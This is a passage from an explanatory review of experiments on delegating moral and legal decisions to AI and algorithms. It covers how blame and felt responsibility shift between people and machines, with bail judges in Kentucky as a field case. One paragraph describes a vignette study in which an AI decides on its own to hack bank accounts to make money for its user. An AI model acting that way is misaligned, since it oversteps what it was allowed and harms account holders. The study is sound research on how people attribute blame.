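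Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. People seem to have had a higher opinion of AI when it could relieve them of a real decision. Hüholt and Szech compare this to "moral wiggle room", ambiguity that lets people act in their own interest and still think well of themselves. Participants could believe what suited them because nobody had told them how good the AI was.

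The shift was small, though, and the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The shift was weakest for the statement that AI could make a better decision than the participant, the belief most relevant to delegating. Participants rated the AI after deciding, so some may have raised their ratings to justify their choice. But about 70% of people who had a real donation and could delegate to an AI made the decision themselves, so they had no delegation to justify. They may have been tempted to delegate too, or a real donation may have made them think harder about what an AI can do.

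Participants in the larger experiment picked their reasons from a list. Those who delegated to the AI were no more likely than those who delegated to a person to say they wanted to hand over responsibility. People gave this reason more often when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech think people may admit to it more readily when nothing is at stake. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory is then consistent with people reporting the motive and with their not reporting it. They also cite interviews by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a fictional layoff decision, in which relief from responsibility was the main motive for delegating to AI. Layoffs have identifiable victims who can resent their boss, which may make the motive stronger or at least easier to recognise.

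Danaher's argument implies that people will delegate difficult choices more readily than easy ones, and the results fit this. In the larger experiment, 16.8% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. Among the students, the figures were 9.8% and 23.7%. This makes it unlikely that most delegators didn't care about the donation. However, these figures combine delegation to an AI with delegation to a human. Participants also rated the difficulty after deciding, so some may have called the choice hard to justify delegating it. Others may have found it hard only because they did not know which charity prevents more deaths per dollar.

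People who delegated the choice felt less responsible for the outcome, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Those who delegated to the AI felt less responsible by another quarter of a point. Hüholt and Szech cannot tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such advantage for machines. Their participants decided jointly with either a person or a machine how to divide money, and the type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. These participants kept part of the decision, as an approver does. Delegating a decision fully to a machine may bring relief that sharing it does not.

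### What changes when somebody can punish

The researchers in the charity experiments made the donations in the participants' names, but no observer rewarded or punished the participants for their choices, and no parent could ask them why a child had gone without a net. The results therefore concern how responsible people feel in private. An approver may have that feeling too, but also has to expect questions from a manager or a court.

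The evidence that outside blame encourages delegation comes mostly from experiments with human delegates. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich divide 20 points, worth real money, among four people. The decision-maker could choose a division or leave the choice to a delegate. A fair division gave everyone five points, while an unfair one gave the decision-maker and the delegate nine each and the other two people one each. In some sessions, one of the two people who stood to lose could pay a point to take up to seven points from the others.

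When punishment was impossible, 6 of 35 decision-makers (17%) delegated, compared with 20 of 36 (56%) when it was possible. They were right to expect lighter punishment if they delegated. Decision-makers who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When a delegate chose it, the decision-maker lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. When other participants played the game ten times, delegation became more common in the later rounds, and the punishers did not become stricter with those who delegated.

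This is strong evidence that people will delegate to avoid punishment, at least when they can gain by it. Both the decision-maker and the delegate profited from an unfair division, so a decision-maker who delegated still had a chance of the money while someone else took most of the blame. Few approvers stand to gain in this way; a doctor who signs off a scan, for example, earns nothing extra if the patient is harmed.

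Bartling and Fischbacher also let people delegate to a computerised die, which nobody could blame and which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. Decision-makers lost 4.64 points to punishment if they chose that division themselves and 2.98 if the die chose it. About 64% of the punishment therefore remained when people delegated to the die, compared with 31% when they delegated to a person. Somewhat fewer people delegated to the die (39%) than to a person, but the samples were too small to establish that the difference was real.

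These percentages can replace the invented value of *d*, the share of blame that remains after delegation, in the earlier model. Under the model's assumptions, more blame makes delegation more attractive only if *d* is below one half. It is below one half for a human delegate and above one half for the die. With *d* = 0.64 and 1,000 units of blame for an error, delegation has an expected loss of 26, against 30 for a proper review. With 2,000 units, the expected losses are 51 and 50, so the person would rather keep the decision. Greater blame could therefore make people more or less eager to use an AI, depending on whether observers treat it like a person or like a die.

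*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* reports a newer experiment with a similar opportunity for selfishness. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT if they accepted a much longer session. About 35% did, so laziness is an unlikely motive. They gave the recipient significantly less than participants who decided without ChatGPT. Using the AI may have made it easier to be selfish, or selfish people may have been more likely to use it. To isolate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility, the researchers also tested an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure.

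### A decision for the boss

People can expect blame for ordinary office decisions, even though these rarely involve fines. Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham (2016) asked participants to imagine booking a hotel for a business trip (described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*). Participants were more willing to pass the choice to an office manager when the room was for their boss than when it was for themselves, especially if all the hotels were unappealing.

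Another version varied whether the boss would know who had chosen the hotel. People delegated more when the boss would know, which supports one condition of the claim about sign-off, that people behave differently when their name stays attached to a decision. But even when the boss would not know, they delegated more often than when booking for themselves. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) concludes that the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate. The motive that Hüholt and Szech studied can therefore exist alongside fear of blame, and removing names would not remove that motive.

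Their participants also avoided delegating if they would remain officially responsible for the outcome, and avoided passing choices to subordinates because they expected to keep the blame. An approver whose name stays on the record is in much the same position, which suggests they would have little reason to hand over the choice. The finding is weaker evidence about deference, because the hotel experiments did not let participants sign someone else's choice unread.

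Steffel and colleagues also found that people were less willing to hand a choice to a coin flip than to another person, since a coin cannot take responsibility. Participants in the charity experiments were willing to delegate to an AI, so they evidently saw it as more than a complicated coin, either because they thought it competent or because they thought it could carry some of the responsibility. A person who flips a coin also sees the result, whereas Hüholt and Szech's delegators never learned what the AI had chosen.

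### Earlier evidence of aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes, even if it outperformed a human forecaster. The aversion seems to be stronger for moral questions. In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray studied decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making these decisions even when the results were good, apparently because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried three remedies, including limiting the machine to giving advice, but found the aversion difficult to eliminate.

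This does not necessarily contradict the charity experiments. A person can think machines should not make moral decisions and still use one to avoid making a decision themselves. Hüholt and Szech compare this with research on driverless cars, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but did not want to ride in one. The charity experiments also compared an AI with a stranger, and someone might dislike both but dislike the AI less.

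*Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) is harder to reconcile with the new results, because its participants also had real tasks to delegate. The tasks affected other people's money, and participants were reluctant to give them to a machine. Impartial observers viewed those who did critically and rewarded them less than people who delegated to a human. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the pattern. Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people may simply be averse to using machines in moral matters.

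The difference may arise because people expect observers to disapprove of using a machine, and so avoid it in public but use it in private. That would count against the idea that blame drives people towards AI, because being watched would make them less likely to use it. But the observers' attitude may depend on the outcome. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) later found that people punished a delegator less when a machine failed than when a person did.

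The task may also matter, because the charity choice had no wrong answer, so nobody who delegated it could be accused of letting a machine make a mistake. The public has also become much more familiar with AI since 2018, and Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people may now trust it more than they trust an average person. Repeating the charity experiment with an observer who could reward or punish the participants would help separate these explanations. Hüholt and Szech propose tracing outcomes back to the person who delegated, which would make the experiment more like a sign-off.

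### When a person can still change the answer

Most organisations that require sign-off want the person to correct the machine, not just to bear responsibility for it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people prefer this arrangement and whether it improves decisions. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. They worked from short profiles with details such as family background and favourite subject, and earned more for accurate predictions.

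For each batch of five profiles, participants could ask for estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them. The first group still chose the model 66% of the time. The second group chose it about 73% of the time and felt more confident in their predictions.

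The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants could not intervene and 18.0 when they could. Participants adjusted 60% of the worst estimates, those off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the better ones. When they did adjust the worst estimates, they also made smaller changes than they made to the others.

Participants may have been unable to tell which estimates were bad, since they saw the same profiles that the model used and got no feedback. This explanation is more likely than laziness, because they changed 63% of all the estimates they received. If a student from a privileged background with high ambitions had done badly in the test, the profile would mislead both the reviewer and the model. An expert might do better, and so might an approver with information that the machine lacks, such as a doctor who has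 examined the patient.

The experiment did not involve a moral choice, and nobody faced blame for a wrong prediction. Participants also chose between a model and another person, so the experiment does not show how many would have preferred to work alone. But it shows that keeping a person involved can make an automated system more popular without making it more accurate. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), participants gave an average answer of 75.

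An explanation of an AI's decision might help reviewers find mistakes, provided they read it. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, showed people an AI's decision in either a moral dilemma or a comparable neutral case and offered them an explanation. Most people wanted to see it, but those more concerned with defending their existing views were less likely to look, especially when the AI had disagreed with them. Reviewers who behaved this way would skip the explanation when they disagreed with the AI, which is when it might help them decide whether to override the decision.

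## Experiments on whether the machine takes the blame

Delegating a choice may make a person feel less responsible, but it protects them from blame only if other people accept the excuse. Lufthansa tried this excuse in 2017, when its ticket prices rose sharply after its biggest competitor on German domestic routes went bankrupt. The airline said its automated booking system had responded to demand. This did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's competition authority said that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". Feier and colleagues describe this case and set out to test whether people can avoid blame this way.

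### When the delegate gets it wrong

The experiment took place in 2019 with 149 people at a German university. Everyone had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The computer picked one puzzle at random, and another participant received a bonus if the answer was right. The delegate was a fellow participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

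The participant whose bonus was at stake could add up to 40 units (€4) to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 40 away. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which one had happened. The average rewards were:

| Possible delegate | Own work, success | Delegated, success | Own work, failure | Delegated, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20.28 | 20.94 | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 8.53 | 12.96 |

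After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine received 4.43 units more than those who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). When the delegate was human, the gap was 0.97 units and not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

That conclusion needs a test of whether the two gaps differ, and the paper only tests each gap separately. Working back from the published p-values gives a difference between the gaps of about 3.5 units, with a standard error of about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Comparing the two groups of delegators directly (12.96 against 8.26) gives a similar result. The evidence that machines are better than people at absorbing blame is therefore weak.

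The amount of blame the machine absorbed also depends on how one measures it. All the averages are positive, so even people who failed usually got a reward, and the penalty for failure was a smaller reward. Failure reduced the average reward by 15.25 units for people who had done the work themselves and by 14.04 units for those who had delegated it to the machine. By this measure, 92% of the penalty remained, because participants also gave somewhat more to machine users who succeeded.

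Decision-makers did not clearly take advantage of the leniency. 56.2% delegated to the machine and 46.1% to a person, which is not a significant difference. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of ten points, which would take about 380 people in each group. Hüholt and Szech found a gap of about that size in their much larger charity experiment. The best predictor of delegation was how many mistakes people thought they had made in the puzzles, and cautious people also delegated more. Both patterns suggest decision-makers were mainly trying to get the right answer for the other participant.

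People also showed some leniency in a much graver scenario. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the general who had deployed it. They seem to have accepted the AI as a suitable target for blame, at least when blaming it only meant answering a survey question, whereas Danaher had predicted that people would look for someone to punish and find no suitable target.

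### A judge who takes the algorithm's advice

Unlike the general, who had handed over the decision, an approver still makes it. Some legal scholars think that deferring to the algorithm still protects the approver from blame. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant reoffends, critics can cite the score as evidence that the judge was wrong, while following the score gives the judge a defense. Albright has suggested that judges setting bail in Kentucky think this way.

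American researchers tested whether the public would blame a judge less for a harmful decision made with an algorithm's advice. They asked 2,765 people, from two nationally representative samples, about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another drunk-driving accident and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or overrode advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

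Respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale. For a judge who overrode a recommendation of jail, the difference was about 6%. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. These differences were small and did not affect whether respondents said they would vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 new respondents, the differences were in the same direction but no longer significant.

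The researchers suspected that people saw deference as a failure to do the job. In the repeat study, respondents were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on their own judgement if the judge had agreed with the algorithm. One respondent said of judges that "they hold the office". Respondents who held this opinion also assigned more blame, and the opinion statistically accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for agreeing. But the extra blame was not statistically significant in that study, and the researchers warn that the 66% estimate is not very robust. Respondents also gave this opinion after reading about the death, when it was easy to say that the judge should have thought harder.

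Blame also seems to depend on the audience. When the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Many people who distrust experts apparently thought the override was reasonable. An approver who answers to a board of specialists might therefore face more pressure to defer to the algorithm than one who answers to the general public.

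For an approver, the most relevant comparison is between agreeing with the machine and overriding it, because the machine has usually made a recommendation by the time a case reaches them. The judge experiment found no significant difference in blame between the two, but it covered only mistaken releases. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed sober, nobody finds out, so a judge worried about blame has a reason to choose jail whatever the algorithm recommends.

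*The Algorithm Let Them Do It*, an MIT research summary (2022), reports a different result for decisions that appeared racially biased. In scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare, participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed. Human advice reduced responsibility by about as much. Bias may be a special case, because people who see a biased decision wonder about the decision-maker's motives, which they don't usually do when a pedestrian dies, and the AI's involvement gives them a less damning explanation.

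### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

An approver can also be seen as a member of a team. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people about a two-member team that processes bank loans. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but the story doesn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 assigned all of it to the human employee they were judging. In some versions, that employee was the participant.

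| Study | Employee judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In every comparison, people held the employee more responsible when the employee was paired with an AI. The kind of harm made little difference, and people reacted to a mix-up over file numbers much as they did to falsified financial records.

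Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by other people, and the employee as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, this perception accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point gap. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The later studies tested two other explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in it, and neither accounted for the gap.

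This looks like a mild moral crumple zone, since the employee takes most of the responsibility without any evidence of being at fault. But the experiment compared working with an AI to working with a human colleague. An employee who had processed the loans alone would have had nobody to share the responsibility with, so 65 out of 100 could still be a relief. The scale also made participants divide a fixed total of responsibility, so every point they took from the AI went to the employee. Respondents in the judge experiment rated each party separately, and they blamed the algorithm without excusing the judge.

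If autonomy is the explanation, people should blame the human less when the AI has more freedom. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with a story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had decided to hack, the ratings were 49.7 and 73.7. Also giving the AI its own goal made almost no further difference. The user's intent may explain some of the shift, because only the first user asked for a crime, and people would probably blame the second user less even if the hacker were human.

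How much blame an approver keeps can depend on how much of the work the AI did, even though a system that stops to ask for approval seems less free than one that acts alone. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 participants read about a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the reviewer assessed the evidence and used AI only to find and organise documents. The rating was 4.44 when the AI wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject, and 3.87 when the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming it.

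The reviewer who did little more than confirm the AI's work therefore received the least blame, which seems to contradict the judge experiment. The most likely explanation is that the judge had the authority to decide and appeared not to use it, while the reviewer's job gave them little to do. People may more readily excuse someone who is given a narrow role than someone who narrows their own role by not looking. If so, an employer who limits an approver to a quick procedural check also gives that approver an excuse. The results can't confirm this, because the three versions changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene all at once. It is also unclear from the surviving records why 18 of the 318 people considered for the study are missing from the results.

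### When blame costs money

Most of these participants could assign blame at no cost to themselves, but those in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) had to spend their own points to punish someone. Real decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person urging them to choose one or the other. Then 633 Americans received 70 points each and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing decision-makers. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

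Decision-makers who chose selfishly without advice lost about 16 points on average. Those who followed an AI's selfish advice lost 13, and those who ignored an AI's advice to be generous lost 18. The figures for human advice were almost the same. Unlike in the judge experiment, following a recommendation reduced the loss somewhat, and overriding one increased it. Intent may explain the difference. Someone who is urged to be generous and keeps the money anyway has shown that they considered the alternative, but a judge who overrides an algorithm may have made an honest mistake.

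The same evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. They held people who had followed selfish advice about 2 points out of 100 more responsible if it came from an AI than if it came from a person, but did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues suggest that evaluators may not have thought so small a difference worth paying to punish. The rating also drew attention to the adviser, while evaluators could punish only the decision-maker. A gap of a few points on a rating scale therefore may not predict what an employer or a court would do. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, likewise distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility.

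Courts have already penalised people who relied on AI for work they submitted as their own. Leib and colleagues describe a lawyer who filed documents containing false information in October 2024 after relying on AI tools. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine. Other lawyers have paid as little as $1,000. A court filing is similar to a sign-off because the lawyer vouches for its contents, and the fines suggest that relying on AI did not remove that duty.

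### How much cover would change an approver's behaviour

In the earlier model, extra blame encourages unread signing or full delegation only if using the machine removes more than half of the blame. These experiments give a rough idea of how much blame remains:

| What the person did | Compared with | Blame remaining | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated a puzzle to a machine | Using their own answers | 92% | Money |
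| Followed an AI's selfish advice | Choosing without advice | 80% | Money |
| Released a defendant on an algorithm's advice | Deciding alone | 100% or slightly more | Rating |
| Confirmed an AI's legal analysis | Assessing the evidence themselves | 63% | Rating |

The last figure treats 1, the bottom of the scale, as no responsibility. The figure for selfish advice would be about 61% if one first subtracted the amount evaluators took from people who had chosen generously. None of these estimates is below half. With 92% of the blame remaining and 1,000 units at stake, full delegation has an expected loss of about 37, compared with 30 for a proper review, so a person who cared only about effort and blame would keep the decision.

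But that threshold assumes a reviewer who catches half of the errors. If a check would catch only one in ten, removing 20% of the blame is enough for extra blame to encourage people to sign without reading. Sele and Chugunova's experiment showed that reviewers this weak are a realistic possibility. A modest reduction in blame matters most to reviewers who are unlikely to spot the machine's mistakes, whose signatures also add the least protection.

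### Judging oneself and judging others

Approvers act on the blame they expect, which may differ from what they would get. Dong and Bocian (2023) found in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* that people judge themselves and others differently when an AI is involved. In their main experiment, 587 Americans imagined that they, or a person called Riley, had $10 to share with a stranger and either split it evenly or kept $8. An AI adviser called Delphi had described keeping $8 as either ethical or unethical. Participants then rated how bad the person should feel and how much blame they deserved, on scales from −50 (worst) to 50 (best).

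| Who kept $8 | AI had called it ethical | AI had called it unethical |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| Riley | −20.8 | −12.9 |

Participants were easier on themselves than on Riley when the AI had endorsed the selfish choice, and harder on themselves when the AI had warned against it. Dong and Bocian conclude that people attribute responsibility to an AI when doing so suits them. An earlier study in the same paper fits that interpretation. People who imagined that their self-driving car had hit a pedestrian judged themselves a little less harshly than they judged another owner, and also thought the car more capable of understanding its surroundings.

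In the table, the AI's approval improved participants' opinion of themselves by 6.6 points, but their opinion of Riley was 7.9 points worse when Riley had followed the AI than when Riley had defied it. Approvers who feel less to blame because the AI agreed may therefore be wrong to expect the same leniency from colleagues. Leib and colleagues found the reverse when punishment cost money, however, so it is too early to say that observers generally resent people who follow a machine's bad advice.

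Nor does self-leniency require an AI. In the last study of loan teams, participants assigned themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they assigned another employee when the partner was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was a human colleague. Dong and Bocian did include a version without AI in a further study, but it compared people of the participant's own gender with people of the other gender, not the participant with someone else. Participants favoured their own gender only when the AI had endorsed the selfish choice. (The paper's significance tests for the two situations appear to be the wrong way round.)

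All these judgements concern imagined behaviour, and participants who rated themselves were not predicting what others would think. A 2023 study by Aschauer and others, cited by Leib and colleagues, indicates more directly what people expect. In it, experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. If approvers reason like those managers, those who want to share blame would ask a colleague for a second opinion before turning to a machine.

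## Bail judges and algorithmic recommendations

Bail decisions show how people act on the blame they expect, because the judge's name stays on the decision and a mistaken release can end up in the news. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first put up money, known as bail. A defendant who cannot pay waits in jail, and a mistaken detention is much harder to see than a mistaken release. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky judge who set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

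The best field evidence on whether algorithms give judges cover from blame also comes from Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied what happened when judges who already had an algorithm's predictions began to receive recommendations as well.

### What changed in June 2011

In Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and telephones a judge within 24 hours. The judge decides on bail in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, these employees used the same checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest. Having another case pending added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee told the judge the risk level but not the point total.

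The checklist is much simpler than modern AI, and every case went to a judge, not just the difficult ones. But the judge's position was much like an approver's, because the judge had a machine's output to consider and the decision took effect only once a named person had made it.

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature, which wanted to reduce the number of people in jail, added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason over the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

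The legislature recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered the low- and moderate-risk cases, about 90% of the total. Judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4. It could have used the same predictions with either cut-off, so the choice between them was political.

### Why a recommendation might change a decision

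In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs. Money bail may put the defendant in jail, and the judge bears some cost for jailing people. Lenient bail may lead to misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, for which the judge takes the blame. The judge demands money when

*P*(jail) × cost of jailing < *P*(misconduct) × blame for misconduct.

Albright assumes that both harms to the judge are purely reputational, and that a judge who set money bail takes no blame for what the defendant does after paying it, because the judge was visibly strict.

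A small reduction in blame can change a bail decision that was already close, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that half of the defendants who get money bail cannot pay, and that jailing someone puts a burden of 10 units on the judge. Money bail then has an expected burden of 5. If misconduct after lenient bail brings 100 units of blame, leniency toward a defendant with a 6% risk of misconduct has an expected burden of 6, so the judge requires money bail. Now suppose a recommendation removes a fifth of the blame, roughly the reduction that Leib and colleagues found for people who followed an AI's selfish advice. The expected burden of leniency falls to 4.8, and the judge releases the defendant. For a defendant with a 10% risk, it falls only from 10 to 8, and the judge still requires money bail.

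A recommendation could also work by changing the judge's estimate of the risk. This is the usual explanation of how algorithms influence people, and in many places its effect would be impossible to distinguish from that of protection from blame, because judges receive predictions and recommendations together. The two explanations predict different outcomes in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to the risk level, and the recommendation followed mechanically from it, so it added no information about the defendant. If recommendations only inform judges' predictions, bail decisions should have stayed the same. If they reduce blame, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

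### Two ways of measuring the effect

Albright first compared the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, an approach called difference-in-differences. The high-risk cases show what would probably have happened without a recommendation, if nothing else affected the two groups differently. The data cover about 131,000 cases. Under the same law, police were also to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

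The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. The increase for low- and moderate-risk defendants occurred at every score from 0 to 13, not just near the cut-off.

The other comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose nearly the same risk, but only those with 13 received a recommendation for leniency. After the reform, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of this gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the cut-off and "high" for those above it, and previous felony convictions were more common just above it. These differences also existed before the reform, when the gap was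 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off.

A weakness of the method is that the reform also required officials to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may therefore have started to receive the prediction and the recommendation at the same time, and Albright had to estimate how many.

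Defendants on both sides of the boundary between low and moderate risk had no recommendation before the reform and received the same one after it. A gap at that boundary should therefore come from the risk label alone.

| Boundary | Gap in lenient bail before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | +2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | +6.2 points |

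The gap before the reform was 80% as large as the gap after it. If judges always used the label after the reform, this suggests that they had already been using it in about 80% of cases. The estimated effect of the recommendation at the higher boundary could therefore include up to a fifth of the label's effect. Albright calculates that the label's effect there was at most 8.1 points, so that fifth is at most 1.6 points. This puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40% for these marginal cases.

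This range is for marginal cases, where the uncorrected figure was about 40%, so it is not a straightforward correction of the 50% figure for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It reflects only uncertainty about the label and leaves out the ordinary imprecision of the estimates. The 80% figure is especially rough because there were less than three months of data from before the reform.

Albright also made a simpler check, looking at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk points, about 7% of cases. Judges did not need an algorithm to see that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. That rise is hard to explain as judges learning something new about the defendants.

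### Whether the reason was cover

Albright describes the results as consistent with reduced liability, a term the paper uses for reputational as well as legal consequences. The study did not observe what judges were thinking or whether anyone blamed them less. Its results make it unlikely that better information explains most of the change. But judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because it was easier, since demanding money from a low-risk defendant now required a reason. Giving one took only a few words on the phone, but the judge had only a few minutes for the whole decision.

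Even if the reason was cover from blame, that cover may have come from the legislature rather than the machine. A judge criticised for releasing someone could reply that lawmakers had recommended it. Older sentencing guidelines seem to work in a similar way without a modern algorithm. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that people's errors in calculating guideline recommendations still affected sentences. Such cover does not require the public to blame a machine, which may help explain why Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's respondents gave judges no such protection.

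Albright also reports that judges in New York City often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In another of Albright's anecdotes, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These anecdotes show that officials and critics use recommendations to argue about blame, but not how often this changes a decision.

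One possible test is whether judges respond more to a recommendation where it protects them better. In a draft of the paper, Albright (2024) found that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score. Albright suggested that a recommendation gives judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. But other differences between those places could explain the pattern, and the 2025 version omits this result.

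*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) provides more direct evidence of motive, from interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted to sometimes using a score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that might appear in it the next day. Judges opened hearings by stating that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When the score was inconvenient, they gave their own view of the case "despite" the score.

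Judges who behave like this use the algorithm as cover without necessarily deferring to it. They can decide what they want and mention the score only if it helps. A high rate of agreement would exaggerate the algorithm's influence, because in many cases these judges would have made the same decision anyway. Kentucky's results are harder to explain this way, since decisions changed when judges began receiving recommendations. But the explanation could still apply if some judges already wanted to be more lenient and had been waiting for a safe way to do it.

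Other judges in the interviews relied on a score for different reasons. Judge Brown found it most useful after rushing into court with no time to read the file. Judge Miller thought the tool was more accurate than a judge's gut feeling, at least for people who were likely to be released anyway, and compared using it to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a Tesla. The interviews cannot establish how much lack of time, trust in the tool and the wish for cover each contribute, and judges may find it easier to admit to a heavy caseload than to a fear of newspaper coverage.

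### What an election does

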